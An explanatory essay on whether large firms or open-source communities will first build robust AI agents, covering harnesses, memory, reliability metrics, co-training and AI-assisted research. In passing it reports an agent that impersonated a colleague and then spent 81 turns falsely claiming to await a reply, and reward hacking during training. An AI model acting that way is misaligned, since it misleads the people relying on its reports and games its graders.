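# Open versus closed development of AI agents: which path reaches robust memory, planning and execution first

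## What an agent's architecture consists of, and what "open" and "closed" mean

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. To repair a program or tidy up a calendar, it needs other software to run commands, keep a record of what has happened and return the results to the model. Engineers call this software the harness, and many papers call it a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six jobs: showing the model its surroundings, managing its context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking the work. The design that joins memory, planning and execution into one working agent is called a cognitive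 architecture, a term that AI researchers and psychologists used long before language models existed.

Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell agents whose models customers can reach only through a service. Other developers publish their harnesses as open-source code, and some firms publish the models themselves for anyone to download. Agents of all these kinds already write software and operate desktop computers, but an agent that finishes a job on one attempt may fail at it on the next. People disagree about who will first build one that remembers, plans and acts dependably over long tasks. Some expect it to come from large firms' proprietary systems, others from open-source communities, and others from networks of narrower agents that nobody owns as a whole. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use words such as "open", "robust" and "first" in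 several senses.

### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes how an agent handles an example request from start to finish. The request is to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

Before the model runs, the harness assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will read. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The prompt starts with general instructions and a list of the available tools, including the format the model must use to request each one. It then specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current folder. The programmer's request comes last.

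In Anthropic's example, the model first requests a run of the test suite. The harness runs it and appends the result, three failures, to the conversation. On the second turn, the model requests to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit and then another test run, and the three failed tests now pass. On the fourth, it outputs only a short text report that the bug is fixed. Because the report contains no tool request, the harness treats the job as finished and returns the report to the programmer.

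The model acted on the computer only through the harness, which can block its actions. When a permission rule blocks a tool, Claude Code sends the refusal back to the model as though it were the tool's result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. The programmer can also cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit.

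The agent can also write notes before it stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two files that outlast a session. The user writes project rules in one, and the agent adds notes to the other as it works. Up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes load at the start of every new session, so if it has noted which command runs the tests, it doesn't have to work that out again.

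### Memory, planning and execution

Such notes matter because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. The harness sends the whole conversation again each time, with the latest result added at the end, which makes separate calls look like a continuous train of thought. The text therefore keeps growing, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (small pieces of text) it can handle in one call. When a Codex or Claude Code session approaches that limit, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file.

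An agent has memory in three places. The context window holds information about the current task. Files and databases hold information that should survive compaction or the end of a session, but the agent can use it only if the harness loads it again when it's needed. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, hold what the model learned in training, such as how the programming language works and what a failed test usually means. They stay fixed during the task unless somebody retrains the model.

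Planning means deciding what to do before doing it. It includes breaking a job into parts, comparing options, and revising the plan when something unexpected happens. Execution means carrying out the chosen action and returning the result. In the auth.ts example, the plan is barely visible because each step follows from the last. Longer jobs need a more explicit plan. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes changes without editing the source files.

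Researchers had divided the work in much the same way decades earlier. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) describes a cognitive architecture as the memories, data representations, processes and interfaces of an agent that stay the same across tasks. ACT-R's designers mainly wanted to model human thought and Soar's to build general AI agents, but the two architectures have nearly the same parts. Working memory holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, as rules with conditions and actions. Declarative memory holds facts and past experiences. On each cycle, the architecture selects one internal action based on the contents of working memory, and the resulting changes start the next cycle.

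Soar and ACT-R plan through long sequences of these small cycles rather than in a separate planning module. When Soar cannot choose its next action, it opens a temporary workspace to reason about the impasse and closes it once the impasse is over. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, so its agents store intermediate results in declarative memory. A coding agent does the same thing when it writes notes to a file because its context is filling up.

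These systems lost favour in AI research because they worked only in domains that logical statements could describe, and they needed many hand-written rules. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, argue that language models remove both obstacles. Their framework, CoALA, keeps the old divisions and puts a language model at the centre. Working memory is whatever persists between model calls within a task. Long-term memory has three kinds: episodic (what the agent did before), semantic (facts about the world and itself) and procedural (how to do things). In each decision cycle, the agent goes through a planning stage, where it proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one, and then an execution stage, where it carries out the selected action. A LessWrong wiki entry calls this kind of system a "language model cognitive architecture" and names AutoGPT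 as the best-known example.

In CoALA, procedural memory is stored both implicitly in the model's weights and explicitly in the agent's code. This affects who can build such a system, because changing the weights requires access to them and the means to train, while changing the code requires only the code. Sumers and colleagues also warn that an agent that rewrites its own procedural memory is riskier than one that only adds facts or experiences, because it can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

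### Why robustness is the hard part

All of these parts exist, and a competent programmer can connect them in an afternoon. Making the result robust is another matter. A robust agent finishes long, varied tasks again and again without a person stepping in to rescue the work, and simple arithmetic shows how much that demands. If a task has N necessary steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. Over 20 steps:

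- 85% success per step gives about 4% overall;
- 95% gives about 36%;
- 99% gives about 82%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even if an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its chance of finishing the whole task drops below one half at 69 steps. Finishing a 100-step task nine times in ten would require a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

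The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls this the textbook picture and notes that real agents depart from it in both directions. Its main omission is recovery. If the edit to auth.ts had been wrong, the second test run would have exposed the mistake and the agent could have tried again, but the formula would still count the task as failed.

Measured results can therefore be much better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks on simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. From that rate, the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which counts only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. Success on different subtasks is also correlated. A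 model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the later part too, so failures are concentrated in a few chains.

Errors also cluster, which has the opposite effect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, using step-by-step human labels for the software and computer-use tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Only 30.5% of runs that contained a first mistake went on to solve the task. Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software agents often overlooked their own errors but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed those errors. Computer-use agents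 noticed more often that something was wrong, but they had less to check a repair against and solved the task 19% of the time.

Wang and colleagues give a small model of why repairing errors matters so much. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about six in ten do. The numbers are invented for illustration, but they show that an agent can become far more dependable by repairing its errors, even if it is just as likely to make them.

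Agents often fail to catch them even with the evidence in front of them. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was kept. It renamed the account it was logged in with "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 72% contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. (A language model did the annotation, so the exact shares deserve some caution.)

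### One success and repeated success

A single benchmark score hides this problem, because an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks scores about the same as one that has a 70% chance of solving each task. Two measures distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers adopted it for code generation, where a program can run many candidates through a set of tests and keep one that passes. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work in which the customer sees every attempt.

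If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability θ on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k  and  pass^k = θ^k.

In practice θ is unknown, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k as the share that contain only successes. These shares are 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and C(c, k)/C(n, k) respectively, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Seven successes in ten runs give an estimated pass@3 of 99% and pass^3 of 29%. Good estimates need many runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, uses 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks.

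Real scores are less extreme because tasks differ in difficulty. In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on desktop tasks in macOS virtual machines. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, solved 73.7% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, that rate would imply a pass@4 above 99% and a pass^4 of about 30%. The measured figures were 85.2% and 58.6%, so the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 had a similar pass@4 of 82.8% but a much lower pass^4 of 38.5%.

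The same pattern appears across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues compared. Their pass@5 scores differ by at most 7 percentage points, but their pass^5 scores differ by up to 44. Retrying until something works would hide most of that difference, and an agent that sends payments or deletes records cannot retry without consequences. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) sensibly reserves "reliability" for repeated attempts under fixed conditions. Even a high pass^k covers only part of robustness, since an agent may repeat short or familiar tasks perfectly and still fail on long or unfamiliar ones.

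### What can be open or closed

The terms "open" and "closed" apply separately to at least six layers of an agent, and most agents in use mix open and closed layers.

The weights most affect what an outsider can do. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own machines for as long as they like. A closed model is available only through its owner's service, and the owner can change or withdraw it. Even specialists can mislabel models. Wan and colleagues had to correct their own launch announcement, which listed a model from the Qwen family as open-weight. Qwen's developer, the Chinese firm Alibaba, publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offers the "plus" versions only as a service.

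Training data and methods form a second layer. Someone with only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot reproduce it from scratch or inspect what went into it. The licence may also restrict how the weights are used. Most open-weight models are therefore much less open than open-source software, where the published code is enough to rebuild the program.

A harness is open source if anyone may read, change and reuse its code, whichever model it calls. The parts of an agent exchange messages in agreed formats called protocols. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can write a connection once, for example to a database, and use it from many harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Protocols also affect how easily a user can swap models. Codex sends its requests in a format called the Responses API, and Bolin notes that users can point it at any service that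 implements that format, not only OpenAI's.

People need computing power to make full use of the other freedoms. The largest open-weight models need expensive specialised chips, so many people who could legally run one rent it from a hosting company and still depend on a service. Finally, governance concerns who accepts changes to the code, sets the terms of use, and chooses whether the next version will be public. A single large firm can publish weights and keep control of all these decisions, so an open ecosystem is not necessarily decentralised. In a decentralised ecosystem, many independent builders and operators work and none can direct the whole.

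Four systems show how the layers combine.

| System | Harness | Weights | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a Claude model | Anthropic's, shipped as a compiled program | Closed | Anthropic controls both parts |
| Codex CLI with a GPT-5 model | OpenAI's, open source | Closed | OpenAI controls the model; anyone may alter their own copy of the harness |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | Open source, run by the user | Closed | The user controls the harness, Anthropic the model |
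| gpt-oss-120b in the basic loop of Inspect AI | Open source, from the UK AI Security Institute | Open, published by OpenAI | Whoever runs it; OpenAI decides whether a successor appears |

None of the four comes with the model's training data. The kind of work an agent does doesn't determine whether it is open or closed. Salman and colleagues put Codex and Claude Code in the same family, development environments built around agents, though OpenAI publishes its harness code and Anthropic ships a binary. The product in the third row can run on different models. Fu and colleagues ran OpenClaw with closed models from three American firms and with Qwen models that anyone can download.

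Codex shows how an open layer can depend on a closed one. Anyone can read the code that runs its loop. But when a conversation grows too long, the harness sends it to OpenAI's server, which returns a shortened version containing an encrypted item. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation so far. The user's computer can store the item and send it back but cannot read it. The server also sets part of the prompt, including the highest-priority message. An agent with an open harness can therefore have a memory that its user cannot inspect, and a developer who copies the harness to use with another model has to replace the part that shortens conversations.

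### What "arrives first" can mean

A claim that one path will reach robust memory, planning and execution first may refer to a demonstration that an agent can do a certain kind of long task at all, perhaps after many failed attempts and with a favorable choice of task. One genuine success is enough, so the appropriate measure is pass@k with a large k.

It may instead refer to the first robust system. That requires repeated success on long and varied tasks without anyone stepping in, so pass^k is much closer to what matters than a single success. The two readings can favour different systems on the same test. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, had the highest pass@5 of all 19 models, at 92.3%. Its score fell by a middling amount when all five attempts had to succeed, and lower consistency separated it from the best models.

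The claim may instead be about wide use, meaning the first capable agent that large numbers of people come to rely on. That depends on price, licences, ease of installation and trust, which neither kind of score measures. A company may keep a robust agent in-house for months, while a fragile one may spread quickly if it is cheap and its users are willing to check its work.

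## The case that large firms will build robust agents first

People who expect large firms to come first usually mean that these firms will build the first robust system, not the first demonstration or the most widely used product. They think robustness comes from a lot of expensive training and repair, and that a firm that owns both the model and the harness can do more of this work than anyone else.

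In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research company SemiAnalysis give a historical version of the argument. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era began when a frontier laboratory finished some promising research, trained an impressive model and jumped ahead. In the agent era, they credit Anthropic with being first to get a model and harness right as one product. They also find that open models caught up faster in each era than in the one before, so their argument is about who arrives first, not who stays ahead.

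OpenAI and Anthropic make their own versions of this argument. Michael Bolin, who leads OpenAI's work on the open-source Codex harness, says in Turing Post's *What is harness engineering?* that engineers and researchers there develop the agent together. Anthropic goes further in the prospectus for its stock market listing, claiming that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that this keeps accelerating development and strengthens the company's lead, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, but a company can face legal trouble for false statements in one.

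### Training the model inside its harness

In co-training, a model learns by reinforcement learning while it works inside the harness that customers will later run it in. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The firm collects tasks that a program can grade, such as a real bug together with tests that fail until someone fixes it.
2. For each task, it starts several fresh sandboxes and has the current model attempt the job in each one, through the real harness.
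3. It records every token the model produced and how probable the model made that token.
4. The grader gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The next round starts with the updated model.

A common scoring rule for the last step, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives attempt i the score

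A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that task, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing.

The harness shapes what the model learns because the model reads its tool formats, error messages and shortened histories, and rewards favour habits that work with them. Someone who rents a closed model can run it in a harness and grade the results, but the service may return only finished text, and the weights stay on the owner's servers. The renter can keep rewriting the prompts and tools, but can't change the model's habits unless the owner sells some kind of custom training.

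OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness present. Its engineer Gabriel Chua wrote in February 2026 that the models learn tool use, compaction and repeated checking this way, and Willison (2026) called his statement the first such acknowledgement from an OpenAI insider. Bolin says the purpose is for the model to have already practised with the tools when the product ships.

*The Harness Hypothesis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a model trained for Codex that adds a tag to its output when it cites a stored memory. The Codex harness reads these tags to count how often each memory is used and to let memories decay. Claude Code doesn't recognise the tag, so if someone runs the same model there, the tag shows up in the user's text, the counts never rise, and memory gets worse without any error message. This fault is easy to fix, since anyone can copy the relevant code from the open-source Codex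 harness. But a model may have many other behaviours that depend on its harness, and its developer may not have documented them all.

Companies that build on rented models try to fit their software to the model's training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, combines its own tools with ones similar to those a new model was trained on, and OpenAI helped it adapt its harness to the Codex models. Companies must repeat this work with every release. Bill Chen and Brian Fioca of OpenAI raised this as the first problem in a talk at an AI Engineer conference, saying that prompts, tools and orchestration that fit one model may need adjusting for the next.

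Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, measured how much co-training helped one small model. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, in each of four coding harnesses. Each copy attempted 293 training tasks 16 times each. They then tested each copy in the harness it was trained in on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

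| Harness | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The pattern does suggest that the fit between model and harness matters. The model gained least in Qwen Code, which comes from its own developer, and most in Codex, where Xu and colleagues think the tools were unfamiliar to it. But even after training, it solved fewer problems in Codex than it had in any of the other three harnesses before training. Much of the 22.6-point gain therefore came from repairing a mismatch that a user could have avoided by choosing another harness. The model did best in Pi, which doesn't belong to its developer.

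Xu and colleagues also didn't test the copies outside the harnesses where they had practised, which is the comparison that would matter most here. Their scores therefore can't separate getting better at fixing bugs from getting better at using Codex. A 4-billion-parameter model may also struggle with an unfamiliar tool that a frontier model would work out from its description.

Other experiments differ on how much there is to gain. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained models on simulated household chores with harnesses that gave different amounts of guidance. A helpful harness worked better when the researchers included it during training than when they added it afterwards. Models trained with the sparsest harness could do well with familiar tools, but their performance collapsed when the researchers merged 13 tools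 into 5 and changed how the model had to call them. This is good evidence for designing the harness early, but at every step the helpful harnesses listed which tools would work, using information from the simulator that would not be available in an office.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got much less out of training in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on attempts recorded in four harnesses, and the average gain in those harnesses was 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how they compared the rewards. They found no clear gain in a fifth harness that the model had not practised in. By contrast, the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.13 points. Training may have helped less than in Polar partly because the main runs learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas the model in Polar kept making new attempts as it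 improved. Owning both the model and the harness does not guarantee the best fit either. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its top score, although Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks.

A more basic objection is that co-training requires a model's weights, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Polar puts a small program between the harness and the model. It accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, passes them to a model on the researcher's own machines, and records the tokens. Researchers don't have to alter the harness or see its code, so Xu and colleagues could train a Qwen model inside Claude Code. They have published Polar's code, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another system that connects unmodified harnesses to a training program.

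Researchers with the weights can also change the harness during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model and beat ordinary GRPO training by 6.4 to 12.6 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, though the full gain depended on keeping the new tools in place after training. According to Le and colleagues, the Kimi team also varied the harness while training Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Co-training therefore gives developers who hold the weights an advantage over those who rent a model, but it gives closed developers no obvious advantage over open-weight developers with the same resources.

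### Money, computing power and practice environments

Large firms expect their resources to put them ahead, though a university group could afford a small round of agent training. In Polar, one pass through the 293 tasks meant 4,688 attempts per harness. Xu and colleagues also ran a much larger Qwen model on 1,638 software tasks to produce training examples. It solved 504 of them, and the whole job took about 64 GPU-hours, or eight hours on a server with eight chips.

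Training agents for long and varied work costs more, partly because each attempt takes longer. The GRPO formula also implies that a task stops being useful once the model always succeeds at it. Le and colleagues kept only 183 tasks on which their recorded attempts included both successes and failures. A developer whose model keeps improving must therefore keep finding harder tasks, each with a working copy of some software or workplace and a reliable way to grade the outcome. Many coding tasks already meet these requirements because programmers write tests for their code. No equivalent stock of tests exists for planning a conference or keeping a client's records accurate over six months.

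Grading is also easy to get wrong. When Xu and colleagues gave every model call in a session the same final reward, without adjusting for the number of calls, they saw significant reward hacking, in which the model collected reward without doing the work properly. Fixing such problems takes skilled people as well as chips.

Large firms can pay for both. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had also agreed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years. These sums cover all of the company's needs, including serving its customers, so they are only a very high upper limit on what it could spend on training agents.

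Heavy spending can also produce misleading progress. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely resemble its tasks. An agent trained that way may look robust until someone gives it different work. Some of the richest firms, including OpenAI and Alibaba, also publish weights, so heavy spending supports the prediction that a large firm will build robust agents first, but not that it will keep its model closed.

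Efficiency gains can also reach outsiders quickly. Xu and colleagues developed a method that anyone can now use. It combines a session's separate model calls into longer training examples, which cut the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

### What firms learn from real sessions

A popular product produces records of agents attempting work that no test designer thought of. The argument is that a firm can look for sessions in which users undid an edit, repeated an instruction or gave up, and use the common failures to create new training tasks or fix the harness. A better agent then attracts more users, whose sessions expose new failures. This could matter especially for memory, because real projects last for months, longer than most tests.

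Anthropic can study how people use its agents on a large scale. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a method meant to preserve privacy. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. A firm trying to improve planning would want to know both findings, but the study doesn't show that training on these sessions made Claude more dependable.

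Real sessions are also harder to learn from than practice tasks. A practice task has a test that passes or fails, but a user who closes the window may be satisfied, frustrated or interrupted. Xu and colleagues had reliable tests for the final result and still ran into reward hacking, because they gave credit to the wrong steps. A firm guessing at success from users' behaviour would have a harder problem. Customers may also refuse to let a firm train on their work.

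Open models also have many users. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts models for others, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. But when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company or on their own computers, its developer may see none of the failures. Some learning from use can still happen without a central owner. Xu and colleagues list OpenClaw-RL, a published system that collects and judges an agent's work in real settings and trains the model on it. A user could improve a personal agent this way, but a community would have to agree to share its records before it could learn from millions of sessions as one firm can.

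### Using unreleased models to build the next ones

Firms can also use their newest models before anyone else has them. Anthropic reports the fastest growth in this kind of use. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. According to the company's October prospectus, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions by September, and the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes.

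Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which a model "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's main internal platform. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

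If AI writes 90% of the code but people still spend weeks choosing experiments and waiting for results, research may speed up only a little. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November, the company was warning that it could imminently reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to an amended prospectus quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations of future models.

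Google DeepMind, which also uses AI heavily, found no significant speed-up when it checked in October. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's edits. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to investment and computing power.

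Google's leaders made stronger claims than the report. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to create its successor and that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* quotes a post by Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, saying that the process speeds up when the team fine-tuning the model asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. Any acceleration may have begun after DeepMind took its measurements or been too small for the index to detect. Neither Brin nor Jain gave figures that could show which explanation is right, so the report is the better evidence.

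The public Codex repository provides some outside evidence. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, the share of working days on which the 41 core contributors each produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

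Even a real speed-up gives a firm a private advantage only if its own models help more than the models outsiders can use. Suppose insiders work s₁ times as fast as they would without AI, outsiders work s₀ times as fast, and the better model stays private for T months. The insiders then gain T(s₁ − s₀) months of extra progress, measured at the pace of work without AI. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, which would put it 114 days ahead of the public release of Fable. If s₁ was below 2, as Anthropic's August statement implies, and AI did not slow outsiders down, insiders gained less than 114 days of extra progress. That lead is useful in a close race and could add up over several releases. Once the model is public, however, an open-source developer can pay to use it in an open harness.

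Large firms' advantage would grow quickly if their models could run most of the research themselves. Anthropic says it does not expect Claude to be able to design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. If the company maintains that oversight, human attention will limit how fast its models can develop their successors, and a less cautious competitor, open or closed, could choose to use less oversight.

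### Integrated products and modular ones

An older business theory ties these advantages together. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argue that integrated products win while performance is not yet good enough for customers. A firm that controls all the parts can redesign one to make up for a weakness in another, which engineers can't do when the parts must connect in a standard way. On this view, an integrated firm should build the best agents while agents still lose track of long tasks.

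Agents' standard connections cover only part of what the model and harness need from each other. A protocol can fix the form of a tool request, but not how a particular model will behave after the harness has shortened its history. In Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, for example, GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but they judged that Opus gave users a better experience and credited this to Anthropic's concentration on its harness.

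Vaughan cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's Codex does better than ChatGPT at agentic tasks because one team builds its model and harness, while ChatGPT has separate model and product teams. Since OpenAI owns both products, the comparison supports close teamwork, not common ownership. An open-weight developer can also have its model and harness teams work closely together.

The standard reply comes from the other half of Christensen and Raynor's theory. Once a product is more than good enough, customers stop paying extra for performance and care more about price, convenience and the freedom to adapt it. Specialists who make separate parts then have the advantage, because buyers can combine the parts they want. Products become good enough for different users at different times. An agent that sorts holiday photographs may already be good enough for its owner, while one that moves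 money for a bank is not. A modular agent could therefore spread widely among users like the photographs' owner before anyone has built a robust one for users like the bank.

Some large firms are already opening up their harnesses. In *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, rickhigh counts three laboratories, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI, that published harness code within six weeks. DeepSeek's version makes every layer replaceable, including the model. As the title suggests, a firm can give away its harness and still charge for its model.

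Bolin's account of Codex supports the same conclusion. The team tries to keep the harness small and gives the model very few tools. Codex has no special tool for reading files, for instance, because the model can read them with ordinary terminal commands, which any developer can teach a model to use. Bolin also expects more of the work to move from the harness into the model. If that happens, owning both the harness and the model will matter less, and large firms will have to rely on having the better model.

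## The case that open-source communities will build robust agents first

The case for open-source communities starts from the expectation, contrary to Bolin's, that much of an agent's robustness will keep coming from the harness, which anyone who can program can improve. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects results more than the choice between models of similar strength. If they are right, the number of people experimenting with harnesses could matter more than the size of any one training budget.

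### Herd's prediction, and why progress was slower

Seth Herd made an early version of this argument in April 2023, after about 20 years as a cognitive scientist studying how the brain directs its own thinking. His post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* discussed AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The model split a goal into subtasks, worked on one, judged the result and chose the next. BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all its code. Herd concluded that improvements might come easily too, and he expected the internet to be full of such agents within a year.

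Herd compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language but no memory of past events and no executive function, the ways a brain directs its own thinking. A harness can supply rough versions of both. Extra prompts make the model choose subgoals, check results and notice when it is repeating steps without progress. The harness also searches text files from earlier steps and pastes the closest matches back into the context window. Herd expected each part to make the others more useful. For example, an agent that has failed to order a hairbrush could identify which part of the job was hard, then search its memory for that part and find a similar order from another website.

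All of this is ordinary programming, and it needs little computing power beyond the calls to the model. Herd therefore expected individuals and small businesses, as well as large ones, to contribute to progress on general AI. He did not predict that the smaller contributors would reach it first, and he warned that the price of calling the best models might hold the approach back.

In a later comment on the post, Herd wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected, for two main reasons. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, because people rarely write out their reasoning in full and the training text contained too little of it. Agents also struggled to read web pages until models could look at them as images. He added that developers were more enthusiastic about better models than better agents. New kinds of model overcame both main obstacles, including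 models specially trained in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Hobbyists could not have overcome them by rewriting prompts, so Herd's revision is evidence against the strong form of the community case, even though DeepSeek published R1's weights.

### The "no moat" memo

A better-known forecast came from inside Google in the same month. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau argued that neither company had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors, and that open-source developers would overtake both.

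His main evidence was what had happened since early March, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Within weeks, outsiders had taught the model to follow instructions and made it run on a laptop. They relied on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a trained model. Suppose one layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, so that the layer uses

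W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. One university group spent about $100 on a chatbot called Koala, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

From this, Sernau predicted that research groups around the world would explore more ideas than Google could, that small models developers could improve quickly would beat giant ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

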